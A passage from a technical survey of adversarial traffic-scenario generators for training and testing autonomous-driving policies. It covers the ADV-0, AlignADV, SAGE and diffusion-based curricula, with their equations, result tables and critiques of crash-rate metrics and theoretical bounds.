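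For step 3, let *Ĵ_k* be the estimated return against path *k*. The probability of choosing that path is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\hat{J}_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\hat{J}_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ sets how strongly the program favours low returns. For three paths with returns of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the probabilities are as follows.

| Estimated return | Probability at τ = 0.1 | Probability at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
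| 0.9 | 0.1% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 1.8% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 46% |

The researchers got the best results with a temperature of 0.1. Always choosing the worst path trained a weaker policy, and a temperature of 5 made the choice too random. Returns in these scenes are often around 40 or 50, so differences between paths can be much larger than in this table. Unless the program rescales the returns, a path whose return is 1 point lower than another's is *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be chosen at a temperature of 0.1. Much of the remaining variety would then come from ties, since all paths that miss every recorded run have the same estimate.

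Once a run begins, the background car keeps to its path whatever the driving policy does. The attacks evolve from one run to the next, but each is a predefined scenario, so it can miss if the policy brakes earlier than it did in its last five runs.

### Training the generator on pairs of paths

ADV-0 trains the generator with an adapted form of direct preference optimisation, a method from language-model training that learns from comparisons between two outputs. The researchers expected that rewarding the generator directly for low returns would be unstable, because paths have many dimensions, the learning signal is noisy, and the generator might settle on a single attack.

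Let *Y_w* be the path with the lower estimated return in a pair and *Y_l* the other path. *G* is the generator and *G_ref* is a frozen copy of its original version. The loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{G(Y_w)}{G_{ref}(Y_w)} - \log\frac{G(Y_l)}{G_{ref}(Y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, *G* and *G_ref* are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the harmful path and halves that of the other. The bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39. With the temperature of 0.05 that the researchers use in this step, the loss falls to 0.659. Further training in the same direction lowers it further.

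The program uses a pair only if the estimated returns differ by more than 5 points and the paths are more than 2 metres apart. This removes comparisons that the rough estimate could easily get wrong, as well as pairs of nearly identical attacks. With no minimum difference in return, the trained policies crashed in 25.5% of test runs instead of 24.0%.

The comparison with the frozen copy is meant to keep the generator close to ordinary driving. In theory, the loss leads to the right balance between low returns and likely paths if the preference labels are partly random, so that either path is often preferred when their estimated returns are close. But ADV-0 always labels the path with the lower estimated return as preferred, so the loss sets no limit on how far the generator can move from the frozen copy. The actual limit comes partly from the small learning rate and the number of updates.

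Refreshing the pairs as the policy improves seems to matter a great deal. In one experiment, the researchers trained the generator on pairs labelled only once, against the initial policy. Policies that then trained against this generator crashed in 37.8% of test runs, compared with 34.4% for policies trained on replayed recordings and 25.5% when the pairs were refreshed. This comparison used only one learning algorithm, TD3, but it supports the idea that the adversary needs to keep adapting as the policy changes.

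The generator can still learn only from paths it proposes, so an attack that isn't among the 32 never enters a pair. *VILTA* (2026) instead uses a vision-language model, which takes in a detailed representation of the traffic and generates difficult scenarios while the driving policy trains.

### Checking the estimated returns

Recorded runs do not react, so the estimate could be badly wrong for a policy that swerves or brakes. To check this, the researchers ran 12,800 full simulations, covering all 32 paths in 20 scenes at four stages of training in each of five training runs.

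The estimate correctly ranked 80% of pairs of paths whose actual returns differed by more than 5 points. The worst path had the lowest estimate in 61% of cases and one of the four lowest in 84%. The driving policy's average return was 43.2 under random attacks, 29.9 under attacks chosen using the estimate, and 27.6 under the worst attacks, so the estimate achieved about 85% of the possible reduction from the random baseline. Using full simulation instead of the estimate during training lowered the resulting policies' crash rate in test runs only slightly, from 24.0% to 23.7%.

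The researchers argue that an adversary that lowers the whole return can find failures other than crashes, such as a car that stalls at a junction or leaves the road. But the car's path in a recorded run is fixed, so a proposed path can change the estimate only if it collides with the recorded one. Even so, 21% of the attacks chosen using the estimate led to a failure without a collision, compared with 8% when the program selected for collisions alone. This is probably because an earlier collision means more lost progress, so selecting by the estimate favours paths that get in the car's way early. If the policy then avoids the crash, the car may still have to stop or leave its route.

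### What a collision rate measures

The researchers compared adversaries by how often the tested car crashed when driven by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and by a policy trained with reinforcement learning on replayed recordings.

| Source of the background car's path | Crash rate, IDM | Crash rate, learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Recording, unaltered | 19.03% | 16.80% |
| ADV-0 before preference training | 40.14% | 36.30% |
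| CAT | 43.13% | 36.84% |
| ADV-0 | 45.83% | 40.68% |
| Hand-written heuristic | 74.70% | 69.64% |

The heuristic bends the background car's path into that of the tested car, with no traffic model to keep it realistic. It caused far more crashes than any learned method, but policies trained against it later crashed more often than policies trained with ADV-0. Its extra crashes were less useful for learning, so the collision rate is not the right measure of an adversary.

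The rate also depends heavily on the set-up. In their own tests, Zhang and colleagues found that CAT made the IDM driver crash in 86% of scenes, or 71% when CAT had only one recorded run to work from. In the ADV-0 tests, CAT reached only 43.13%. Part of the difference may come from the choice of scenes, because the IDM driver crashed in 34% of unaltered scenes in Zhang's tests and 19.03% in the ADV-0 tests. ADV-0 beat CAT by 2.7 percentage points, which is small compared with the difference between the two studies' results for CAT, about 28 points even using the 71% figure.

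The crash rate in heuristic scenes varies even within the ADV-0 experiments. In the comparison above, a policy trained on recordings with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, crashed in 69.64% of these scenes. In the later tests of trained policies, the same kind of policy crashed in 38.1%. The researchers do not explain the difference.

A better measure of an adversary meant for training is how well the driving policy performs afterwards, especially against attacks it has not trained on.

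### Are the trained policies safer?

The researchers trained policies on 400 scenes and tested them on 100 others. They used six reinforcement-learning algorithms, with five training runs for each. Every policy faced five kinds of traffic, including attacks from SAGE, an adversary that none of the policies had trained against. The table gives average crash rates.

| Test traffic | Trained with ADV-0 | ADV-0 without preference training | CAT | Heuristic | Recordings |
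|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 0.159 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.209 |
| ADV-0 | 0.289 | 0.317 | 0.332 | 0.331 | 0.374 |
| CAT | 0.271 | 0.299 | 0.313 | 0.311 | 0.368 |
| SAGE | 0.263 | 0.270 | 0.307 | 0.312 | 0.339 |
| Heuristic | 0.217 | 0.239 | 0.261 | 0.279 | 0.310 |
| Average | 0.240 | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.287 | 0.320 |

Policies trained with ADV-0 had the lowest crash rate in every row, even against the heuristic, where policies trained on that attack might have had an advantage. They also crashed less in unaltered traffic, unlike the policy that Niu and colleagues trained. They completed 71.0% of their routes on average, compared with 67.6% for CAT and 64.4% for training on recordings, so they did not avoid crashes by driving timidly.

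The gain over CAT is 3.9 percentage points. Roughly half of it remained without preference training, so the new way of choosing paths contributed about as much as training the generator. This varied between algorithms. With TD3, ADV-0 without preference training had a higher average crash rate than CAT (31.4% against 28.1%).

ADV-0, CAT and SAGE also build on the same kind of path generator, so their attacks probably have much in common, which makes SAGE a weaker test of unfamiliar danger than an adversary with a different design. The "ADV-0" traffic in the table uses the generator before preference training. Against the fully trained adversary, the average reward of ADV-0's policies fell by a further 2.5%, compared with 4.9% for policies from the version without preference training.

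All these policies drive poorly. Even the best crash in about 16% of unaltered nine-second scenes. The simulator may cause some of those crashes, because a replayed car cannot brake for a policy that drives differently from the recorded driver. The results show that ADV-0 improves weak policies more than the alternatives do. A good driving system might gain less, since its remaining failures could occur in situations the generator never produces.

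The extra training is fairly cheap. On two graphics processors, ADV-0 took 5.9 hours and CAT took 4.0.

### Planners and recorded near-misses

ADV-0 can also train planners that output a path several seconds long instead of steering and pedal commands. Two such planners, PlanTF and SMART, had first learned by imitating recorded drivers. PlanTF scores several possible paths, and SMART builds a path piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. After further training with ADV-0, PlanTF's average crash rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3%, and SMART's fell from 39.6% to 30.5%.

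Most of the improvement was in attacked scenes. In unaltered recordings, PlanTF's rate fell only from 22.0% to 19.9%, and SMART's from 25.5% to 23.0%. The experiment did not include a version of either planner trained with the same reinforcement learning in unaltered traffic. Imitation learning does not penalise a planner for crashing, but the reinforcement learning did, so some of the gain could come from the change of training method rather than from the adversary.

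Another test used dangerous moments from real traffic. The researchers searched 500 additional recorded scenes for very short times to collision (TTC), close crossings, harsh braking or jerky driving, and unusual patterns of movement. They then tested the trained policies in simulations of those scenes, once with the other cars following their recorded paths and once with reactive rule-based drivers. The table shows averages for the reactive traffic. A near-miss here is a run without a collision in which the TTC falls below 1 second or the distance falls below half a metre.

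| Training | Average smallest TTC | Near-miss rate | Time when avoiding a crash needs braking above 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 0.99 s | 63% | 34% |
| CAT | 0.83 s | 83% | 45% |
| Heuristic | 0.86 s | 74% | 49% |
| Recordings | 0.59 s | 90% | 70% |

ADV-0 did best on all three measures. However, the reported results for these scenes do not include a crash rate, so a policy could have improved its near-miss rate by turning near-misses into crashes. ADV-0's longer TTC and reduced need for hard braking make this an unlikely explanation for its lead, but a crash count would settle the question. When the other cars followed their recorded paths, policies trained on the heuristic had a slightly longer average TTC than ADV-0's, 1.60 seconds against 1.53.

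The samples are also small. The four categories make up 7.4%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 5.2% of the scenes. If those are shares of the 500, they contain about 37, 17, 16 and 26 scenes.

### The convergence theorem

The researchers prove two main theorems about ADV-0. The first addresses the circular training in the example with two gaps by giving conditions under which the adversary and the driving policy settle at a Nash equilibrium.

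The proof adds a penalty for moving the generator away from its original version. The penalty is τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. For a fixed driving policy, the ideal adversary then chooses path *Y* with probability

$$G^*(Y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, G_{ref}(Y)\, e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path becomes more likely if it lowers the policy's return, but a path that was very unlikely to begin with needs a large effect to compensate. This adversary mixes its attacks and shifts the mixture gradually as the policy changes, whereas the adversary in the example switched completely from cutting in to braking.

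Next, the proof treats one round of perfect improvement by both sides as an operation *T* on the estimated value of each state. For any two sets of estimates *V* and *U*,

$$\lVert TV - TU \rVert_\infty \le \gamma \lVert V - U \rVert_\infty$$

The double bars stand for the largest difference in any state. With a discount factor of 0.99, each round reduces that difference by at least 1%, so at least half of it is gone after 69 rounds. The values therefore converge to the equilibrium values from any starting point.

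The actual training differs from this ideal. ADV-0 compares 32 paths instead of all possible ones, misranks about a fifth of clearly different pairs, and stops each update long before it reaches an optimum. The driving policy trains on its ordinary reward, without the penalty that the proof includes. The adversary also commits to one path for the whole run, whereas in the proof it can choose again in every state.

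In an appendix, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* acknowledges several of these differences and treats the theorem as describing an idealised game. None of five longer training runs, of 2 million steps each, diverged. This is better evidence of stability than the theorem, though it does not show that training reached an equilibrium.

### The real-world bound

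The second theorem sets a lower limit on the driving policy's return in real traffic:

$$J(\pi, P_{real}) \ge J(\pi, P_\psi) - \frac{\gamma V_{max}\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(G \parallel G_{ref})\right]}$$

The first term on the right is the return against the adversary. The second allows for the difference between adversarial and real traffic. *V_max* is the largest magnitude a state's value can have. A policy that does well against an adversary close to ordinary traffic should also do reasonably well in ordinary traffic.

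The difficulty is the size of the second term. Take a discount factor of 0.99, a maximum value of 50 and a divergence of only 0.01. The subtracted amount is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 50 \times \sqrt{2}}{0.01} \times \sqrt{0.01} \approx 700$$

If the policy's return against the adversary is 46, the theorem guarantees a real-world return of at least 46 − 700 = −654. This guarantee is uninformative because, with a maximum value of 50, no policy can score below −50. Reducing the subtracted amount from 700 to 10 would require a divergence of about 0.000002. In the longer training runs, the researchers measured a divergence of 0.27, which would raise the subtracted amount to about 3,600.

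A related theorem gives an upper bound on the expected safety cost, such as the number of crashes. With the same discount factor and divergence, and a cost of 1 per crash, the bound is the expected cost in adversarial traffic plus 1,400. This bound is uninformative because a run ends at the first crash, so its cost cannot exceed 1.

The divergence in the formula also leaves out step 3, where the program favours harmful paths among those the generator proposes. In the example with three paths, a temperature of 0.1 moves the probabilities from a third each to 98%, 1.8% and 0.1%. This shift alone is a divergence of about 1.0, even if the generator has not changed.

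The researchers say that training improves this lower bound, which is true whenever the return against the adversary rises and the divergence stays the same. But a developer learns nothing about safety when the guarantee rises from −654 to −650. The proof also assumes that the original generator closely reproduces real traffic. If real drivers do something that DenseTNT never predicts, the theorem does not cover it, even if the divergence is small.

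## Keeping generated scenarios difficult but avoidable

ADV-0 trains its generator to prefer whichever path makes the driving policy perform worse. The policy performs very badly when it has no escape, so the generator may learn to produce crashes that no driver could prevent. Several groups have tried to keep attacks difficult but avoidable. They first need to determine whether a crash was avoidable, meaning that the car could physically have done something to prevent it.

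### When a cut-in leaves no way out

Suppose the vehicle under test is travelling at 25 metres per second when a background car cuts in at 15. If the background car holds that speed, the vehicle under test has to lose 10 metres per second before the gap closes. The smallest gap from which braking works is

$$d_{min} = \Delta v\,\rho + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2a}$$

where Δ*v* is the closing speed, ρ the reaction time and *a* the hardest possible braking. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which describes a crash-scenario generator based on language models, assumes 6.5 metres per second squared for *a*. The table uses that value for both cars.

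| After cutting in, the background car | Gap needed, instant reaction | 0.5 s reaction | 1 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds 15 m/s | 7.7 m | 12.7 m | 17.7 m |
| brakes to a stop | 30.8 m | 43.3 m | 55.8 m |

If a background car cuts in 10 metres ahead and holds its speed, only software that starts braking within 0.23 seconds can avoid a collision. If the background car brakes hard instead, a driver who takes half a second to start braking can't avoid a collision even when the gap is 40 metres.

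Steering can also prevent a crash. At a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, a car moves 2 metres to the side in one second, roughly enough to clear the car in front if the next lane is free. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, swerving takes 10 metres and braking takes 7.7. At 20 metres per second, swerving takes 20 metres and braking takes 30.8. A test based only on braking will therefore label some fast cut-ins unavoidable when a swerve would have worked.

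*Teach-to-Crash* uses a quick rule for both manoeuvres. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds before impact, the car had 5 metres of free space to one side or more clear road ahead than *v*²/(2*a*) + 1.5 metres. At 25 metres per second, the required distance ahead is about 50 metres. The rule treats the car ahead as if it were standing still, so it requires far more clear road than the first row of the table. But it also counts free space at the side when the car has no time left to use it. Its designers call the resulting rate of avoidable crashes weak evidence.

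A more careful test searches for a path that the car could have taken to avoid a collision. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, generate the attack first and then hold it fixed while a program searches for a response. They keep the tested car on its original path until the attack has begun and a reaction delay has passed. Without the delay, the program could make the car brake before the attacker had moved, because it has the whole scenario available. In one generated highway cut-in, braking at 2.8 metres per second squared was enough. If a program instead optimises the attack and the escape together, the terms that protect the tested car can push the attacker away and cancel the attack.

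### Why unavoidable crashes spoil tests and training

Xiao and colleagues argue that a crash rate loses credibility as a test result if it mixes crashes the system should have avoided with crashes nobody could have avoided. Suppose an adversary causes unavoidable crashes in 30% of runs and avoidable ones in another 10%. Halving the avoidable crashes would lower the total only from 40% to 35%, so the engineers would see a small improvement even though they had removed half of the planner's failures.

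When a crash is unavoidable in training, the policy receives the same large penalty whatever it does. Because every action has the same return, the policy cannot learn which is better, as in the uncritical moments that dense reinforcement learning discards. It can still incur the penalty less often by avoiding such situations. If cars in the next lane sometimes swerve into the policy's car as it draws level, the policy may learn never to overtake.

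In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) found such timidity in some driving policies. They trained the policies on different kinds of attack and tested them on attacks from their own generator, SAGE.

| Training | Crash rate | Route completed | Average speed, compared with training on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 44% | 62% | |
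| Hand-written attack | 33% | 50% | 32% slower |
| CAT | 37% | 58% | 22% slower |
| SAGE | 31% | 69% | 2% faster |

The policy trained on the hand-written attack crashed less than the one trained on recordings, but it completed only half of its route. Nobody measured how many of the training attacks were avoidable, so unrealistic driving by the attackers could also explain the difference. The evidence against CAT is mixed, because in ADV-0's tests, policies trained with CAT completed more of their routes than policies trained on recordings.

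### An expert driver that labels the attacks

AlignADV, the training method that *From Attacks to Curricula* presents, starts from a strict definition. A scenario φ′ is solvable if at least one policy out of all possible policies Π gets through it safely:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi, \varphi') \ge \delta_{safe}$$

Here *J* is the policy's return and δ_safe is a minimum safe value. Nobody can try every policy, so the researchers use one rule-based expert driver instead. It receives the exact positions of every other vehicle over the next few moments. If it predicts a collision from the front or side, it brakes. If a car is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear, it accelerates. Otherwise it follows its lane at about the speed of the surrounding traffic. A scenario counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route.

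DenseTNT, the path generator that CAT and ADV-0 also use, proposes 32 paths for a background car, and the expert drives against each one in the simulator. The program pairs a path the expert survived with one it did not, and trains the generator with direct preference optimisation to favour the first. If the expert survives all 32, the scene provides no pairs. If the expert survives none, the program trains the generator to favour paths that let the expert get further along the route.

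ADV-0 uses almost the same training step in the opposite direction, to make harmful paths more likely. AlignADV makes scenarios hostile after its training step, by picking from the generator's proposals the path most likely to hit the car controlled by the current driving policy, much as CAT does.

Fine-tuning reduced unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, raising the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The remaining attacks were about as varied as before and about as close, with the average smallest time-to-collision unchanged at 0.58 seconds. The same expert supplied the training labels and the final count, so the solvability figures show that the generator learned to suit this expert. These figures also cover all the proposed paths. Before fine-tuning, unsolvable paths could have made up a much larger share of those the program would pick as attacks, because the program looks for collisions.

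### Predicting what the current policy can handle

The expert determines which attacks the generator learns to produce. A second program estimates whether the current driving policy would survive a given scenario, and this estimate determines which scenarios the policy trains on.

Simulating every scenario after every update would take too long, so the program predicts the result from two kinds of information. The first is what the policy does in 149 fixed traffic situations, some typical and some dangerous. Its steering and acceleration commands form a list of 298 numbers, which the researchers call a behavioural fingerprint. The second is specific to the scenario. The program takes 20 moments from an earlier version's run and records what the current policy would do at each, along with the returns that the policy's own critics and those of two pretrained experts estimate for these actions.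 A neural network uses all this information to predict the probability of success, *p*.

The prediction was right in 72.9% of cases. In the 10% of cases where the network was most confident of failure, the policy failed 88.5% of the time. The fingerprint contributed little to this figure, which was still 87.4% without it.

Each scenario's chance of selection is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is its predicted probability of success. For three scenarios with predictions of 90%, 50% and 10%, the chances are 7%, 33% and 60%. The program updates these chances every 25,000 simulation steps. It may also have the generator turn the selected scenario into a new attack, so the prediction influences where attacks appear. The probability of a new attack rises from zero to 90% over the first half of training.

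This rule gives the most weight to scenarios in which the policy has no chance, so it would concentrate on unavoidable crashes if the expert had not removed most of them first. A weight of *p*(1 − *p*) would favour the scenario with even odds, choosing it 58% of the time and each of the others 21%.

An earlier method used the same weighting without an expert. In *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula*, Niu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict the current policy's crashes and used its predictions to weight their sampling from a fixed library of scenarios. To check that the selection suited the policy being trained, they made one policy less aware of cars on its front left. The share of selected scenarios with a car there rose from 17% to 28%. They also found that a policy trained only on scenarios it had failed became fairly good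 at hard cases but could no longer handle some easy ones. Weighted sampling limits this problem because it still includes easy scenarios occasionally.

### What AlignADV changed

The researchers trained policies with TD3 on 382 recorded scenes and tested them on 98 others, with and without attacks.

| Training | Crash rate, ordinary | Route completed, ordinary | Crash rate, attacked | Route completed, attacked |
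|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 18.65% | 73.69% | 40.31% | 65.77% |
| CAT | 15.95% | 75.73% | 35.77% | 67.68% |
| Solvable attacks, random choice | 14.79% | 77.84% | 33.27% | 70.10% |
| Solvable attacks, chosen by predicted success | 11.80% | 79.30% | 31.37% | 71.66% |

The full method cut CAT's crash rate in ordinary scenes by about a quarter and also raised route completion, so the policy did not become safer by stopping early. Most of the reduction came from choosing scenarios by predicted success. Making the attacks solvable lowered the crash rate by only 1.16 percentage points, about one scene in 98, which is less than the standard deviation of 2.57 points between training runs. Its effect on route completion, about 2 points in both kinds of scene, is somewhat more convincing.

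CAT's policies again completed more of their routes than those trained on recordings. The results are therefore evidence that solvable attacks make better training material, but not that ordinary adversarial training makes a policy overly cautious.

AlignADV reportedly needed 40.6% fewer training steps than CAT to bring the crash rate below 16%. CAT's final rate was 15.95%, so it crossed that threshold only near the end of training. The difference might have been much smaller with a slightly higher threshold.

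### A difficulty setting from saved adversaries

Other researchers let the tester set the strength of an attack. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search*, derive this setting from the adversary's training. A reinforcement-learning adversary learns to cut in front of one particular driving policy, slow it down and cause a collision. The program saves copies of the adversary's network as it improves, then keeps those whose average returns are spaced evenly up to the maximum and labels them in steps of 0.2.

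Each saved adversary drives in simulated traffic to produce 10,000 records. A final network is trained on all the records to choose an action based on the traffic situation and a difficulty factor between 0 and 1. The tester can therefore set a difficulty between those of two saved adversaries, or change it during a run.

With the factor at 0.2, the background car changed speed smoothly and hardly affected the car behind. At 0.5, it cut in more aggressively, with sharp acceleration and braking. At 0.8, it kept up the pressure until the cars collided. In another run, the researchers started the factor at 0.13 and finally raised it to 1, which also ended in a collision.

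These numbers rank attacks by the adversary's success against one driver. A difficulty of 0.5 means the adversary earns about half its maximum return against that driver, but another driver might find the same scenario easy or impossible. The scale does not show where crashes become unavoidable, and the collisions at the top may lie beyond that point. The experiments tested only the generated scenarios, so they do not show whether gradually raising the difficulty factor produces a better driving policy.

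### SAGE: adjusting the attack without retraining

Nie and colleagues built SAGE to balance hostility against realism after training has finished. They start with one pretrained path generator and fine-tune two copies, one mostly for hostile paths and the other mostly for realistic ones. In both cases, a path that stays within the road rules and boundaries on the map always beats one that does not. The program then mixes the two copies' network weights:

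$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{real} + \lambda\,\theta_{adv}$$

If a weight is 0.2 in the realistic copy and 0.6 in the hostile one, it is 0.3 at λ = 0.25. Averaging the weights works here because both copies started from the same network and stayed fairly close to it. With two unrelated networks, it would usually produce nonsense. λ changes the generator that proposes paths, while ADV-0's temperature changes only which proposed path the program picks.

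The table shows how often SAGE's attacks succeeded at three settings, first against a car that replays its recorded path and then against a learned policy that reacts. The realism penalty applies to the tests with the replayed car, and lower is better.

| Generator | Success against replay | Success against learned policy | Realism penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, weight 0 | 16% | 11% | 0.33 |
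| SAGE, weight 0.5 | 50% | 14% | 0.48 |
| SAGE, weight 1 | 76% | 28% | 1.43 |
| CAT | 95% | 30% | 8.94 |

Against the learned policy, SAGE at full strength came close to CAT while driving far more realistically. But the effect of the strength setting is less even than it appears in the replay results. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 tripled the success rate against a replayed car, which cannot react, but added only about 2 points against the learned policy, which can.

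For training, the program gradually raises both λ and the share of attacked scenes. Training this way produced the fast, relatively safe policy in the earlier comparison. On CAT's attacks, that policy crashed slightly more often than one trained with CAT (30.7% against 29.8%) but completed more of its routes.

SAGE checks that the attacker's path is possible and plausible, but not that the tested car can escape. Even a realistic lane change can leave the car no room. *From Attacks to Curricula*, which shares several authors with SAGE, criticizes earlier work for this omission and adds the expert driver to address it.

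### Adversarial diffusion as a curriculum

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, take a diffusion model that has learned from recordings to turn random noise into traffic, and steer it towards crashes. Their program first simulates the scene normally and looks for groups of cars with short times to collision. A language model then rules out cars that could not plausibly interfere, such as most parked ones. At each step of noise removal, the program adds the correction

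$$u = -g^2\left(\nabla V_{feas} + \eta\, M\, \nabla V_{adv}\right)$$

where *g* sets the amount of noise. The first term steers all cars away from impossible or illegal movements. The second steers towards a failure, and the mask *M* limits it to the selected cars. The intensity η sets how strongly they attack. Partway through, the program also blends in a rough plan of the attack, so that the cars' movements fit together.

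Both terms are necessary. In one comparison, the tested planner crashed in 3.57% of runs with only the first term, 87.86% with only the second and 51.43% with both. Adding the rough plan to both terms raised the crash rate to 57.14%. In the main tests, the method caused crashes in 60.29% of runs on the nuScenes dataset, compared with 51.28% for the next best generator, STRIVE. On another dataset, nuPlan, the method caused crashes in 78.57% of runs, compared with 57.14% for the best alternative.

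The program turns the attacks into a curriculum by generating them against the current policy, updating the policy on the results and repeating the process at a higher intensity. Guo and colleagues used the attacks to improve a rule-based planner. On the scenes used for tuning, its failures fell by 100% at intensity 1 and 43% at intensity 2. On separate test scenes they fell by 30% to 37.5%, so part of the improvement was specific to the tuning scenes. Guo and colleagues did not include a comparison with a constant intensity, which would show whether raising it gradually helps.

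The planner's average acceleration also fell sharply on the test scenes, which the researchers interpret as more cautious driving. They do not report route completion, so some of the lower failure rate may have come from overly cautious driving. The method limits how the attackers may drive but does not check whether the planner could have avoided a collision. At a fixed intensity, the original planner was hit from behind in 29% of runs, and a car often cannot prevent that kind of collision.

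### When a better driver would have survived

A reference driver can prove that a crash was avoidable by driving the same scenario without crashing. If it does crash, the scenario may only be beyond its skill. A program that discards every scenario the reference driver fails will also discard some that a better driver would survive, and these may be the ones a good driving policy most needs.

This can happen with AlignADV's expert. Suppose a car cuts in 25 metres ahead at a closing speed of 20 metres per second. Braking takes 31 metres, so the expert crashes and labels the attack unsolvable, even though a driver could avoid the crash by swerving into a free lane, which takes only 20 metres. The generator then learns to produce fewer attacks of this kind, and the driving policy gets less practice at swerving. The route requirement can cause the same error, because an expert that stops safely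 and waits may complete less than 85% of its route.

The expert's access to future information causes the opposite error. The expert can brake for a cut-in before a real driver would have any sign of one, so it survives some attacks that are unavoidable in practice.

The lost scenarios probably matter little for the policies in these experiments. The expert failed on only 4% of the original paths, and even the best policy crashed in 31% of attacked scenes, so it had plenty to learn from attacks the expert could handle. A policy as skilled as the expert would have much less to learn from them. The current policy's failures do not cause a similar loss, because AlignADV uses a scenario more often when the policy's predicted success is low.

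*From Attacks to Curricula* proposes replacing the single expert with several more advanced ones. If a scenario counts as solvable when any expert survives it, adding an expert never removes a scenario from the accepted set. Including an expert that swerves would keep the 25-metre cut-in. But if every expert is given information about the future, the group will also accept more attacks that no real driver could survive.

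Other researchers try to calculate the largest feasible region, the set of all states from which the car can still avoid a crash. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, used an estimate of this region to train adversaries that produce near-misses while leaving the tested car a way out. In principle, the calculation considers the best possible driver:

$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\max_{t} h(s_t)$$

Here *h* is positive when the car violates its safety distance. A state *s* belongs to the region if *V*\* is not positive, which means that some policy π stays safe at every later moment. In practice, the program estimates the region from simulated runs in which the tested car usually follows one fixed policy. *SaFeR* (2026), which describes a later generator based on the same idea, states that such runs reveal only part of the true region.

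Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, respond by judging physics and skill separately. One score, σ, measures whether the crash is still physically avoidable, and another, φ, estimates the danger to the current driving policy. The adversary's policy π then maximises total danger *J_φ* while keeping total feasibility *J_σ* above a chosen level:

$$\max_{\pi} J_\varphi(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_\sigma(\pi) \ge \varepsilon$$

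Ruan and colleagues derive the physical score from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which uses larger distances that would rule out many avoidable near-crashes. Their score assumes that the car reacts instantly and brakes as hard as possible, and it allows for how far the car could move sideways before impact. They report that the collision rate was 6.2 percentage points higher, that few scenarios were physically impossible, and that policies trained on the generated scenarios crashed less.

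This physical test does not depend on any planner's skill, but it counts too many crashes as avoidable. It assumes an instant reaction, which no real system has, and the printed formula considers only the tested car and its attacker, so the sideways escape may lead into a third vehicle. A tester could combine the test with a reference driver. Crashes that fail the physical test are of little use, and crashes that the reference driver avoids point to a fault in the SUT. Engineers would then need to examine only the crashes that pass the physical test but that the reference driver also fails to avoid.

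## What the methods share, where they differ and what they miss

All the main systems so far test a vehicle among background drivers that researchers trained or selected in simulation. The systems differ in what those drivers are rewarded for, whether the vehicle under test also learns, and what a developer can conclude from the result.

| System | What the background drivers maximise | SUT during training | How often they respond | What keeps them plausible | Question the result answers |
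|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' lane-change adversaries | Lost score for the vehicle under test | Frozen | Every step | Penalty for breaking traffic law, no steering | Can it fail? |
| Cai and colleagues' series | New kinds of crash with poor responses by the SUT | Frozen | Every step | Deduction for breaking traffic rules | Can it fail, and in how many ways? |
| Ma and colleagues' social drivers | Their own driving reward, adjusted for how others fare | Not involved | Every step | No hostile goal | Can it fail in ordinary conflicts? |
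| Dual-DM | Normal driving reward, plus space taken from the vehicle under test | Frozen | Every step | Crash penalty, normal driving outside the zone | Can it fail? |
| Dense reinforcement learning | Precision of the crash-rate estimate | Frozen | Every step, with attacks only at critical moments | Probabilities from recorded human driving | How often would it fail? |
| CAT | Probability of a path times its chance of a collision | Learning | Once per run | Pretrained path generator | Does training on failures help? |
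| ADV-0 | Low return for the driving policy | Learning | Once per run | Generator that starts from ordinary driving | Does training on failures help? |
| AlignADV | Chance of a collision, among paths that are mostly survivable | Learning | Once per run | Path generator and expert driver | Does training on failures help? |

The three training methods in the table fix the attacker's path before each run, so each attack takes little enough computation that training can use thousands of them. The methods that test a frozen SUT use more computation on attackers that react during the run.

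### Why the headline numbers cannot be ranked

Chen and colleagues' adversaries made a learned planner crash in 90.6% of runs, and Dual-DM made a different planner crash in 41%. These rates don't show which adversary is stronger, because the planners, roads, run lengths and penalties for bad driving all differed. Either planner might have crashed much more or less often in the other's traffic.

The largest differences often come from how the tested car drives. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports a 92.60% success rate for a generator that assigns one car to hit the tested car and up to two others to block its escape routes. In that test, the tested car replayed its recorded path and could not react. Against three controllers that do react, the generator had to diagnose failed attacks and try again, which raised its success rate by 8.00, 7.20 and 14.00 percentage points. The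 92.60% is not directly comparable with Dual-DM's 41%, which was measured against a car that can brake.

Whether a test fails can also depend on the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each failing test in three simulators and accepting the failure as valid only if it occurs in all of them. Wu and colleagues ran Dual-DM only in CARLA, so some of its 206 crashes might not occur in other simulators.

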